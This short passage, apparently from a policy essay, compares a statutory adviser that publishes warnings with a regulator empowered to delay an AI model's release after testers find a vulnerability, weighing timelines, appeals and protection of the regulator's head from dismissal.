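In this example, the law creates a statutory adviser and requires the company and the minister to answer its findings. The adviser's director sends them both a written finding on Monday. The law allows 72 hours for urgent findings, so both must reply by Thursday. The company writes that it will release the model with the quick fix, and the minister must say whether she accepts this. On Friday the adviser publishes both replies and a short warning that leaves out the method. Hospitals have the weekend to prepare, and some customers may postpone using the model, but the company can still release it.

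A regulator with power to delay releases warns the company on Tuesday, considers its answer on Wednesday, and on Thursday suspends the release for 45 days, which is long enough for the repair. The company can appeal, and may be right to. If the attack works only on the testers' simplified network, the delay has cost the company money and kept a useful tool from hospitals that wanted to find their own weaknesses. If the law's threshold is as high as the FRONTIER Act's, lawyers may spend the week arguing about whether 50 people could die.

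The regulator's head also needs more protection than the adviser, because a company has much more to gain from getting an order stopped than from getting a warning softened. If the minister can dismiss the head just before an order is due, the order may never be issued.
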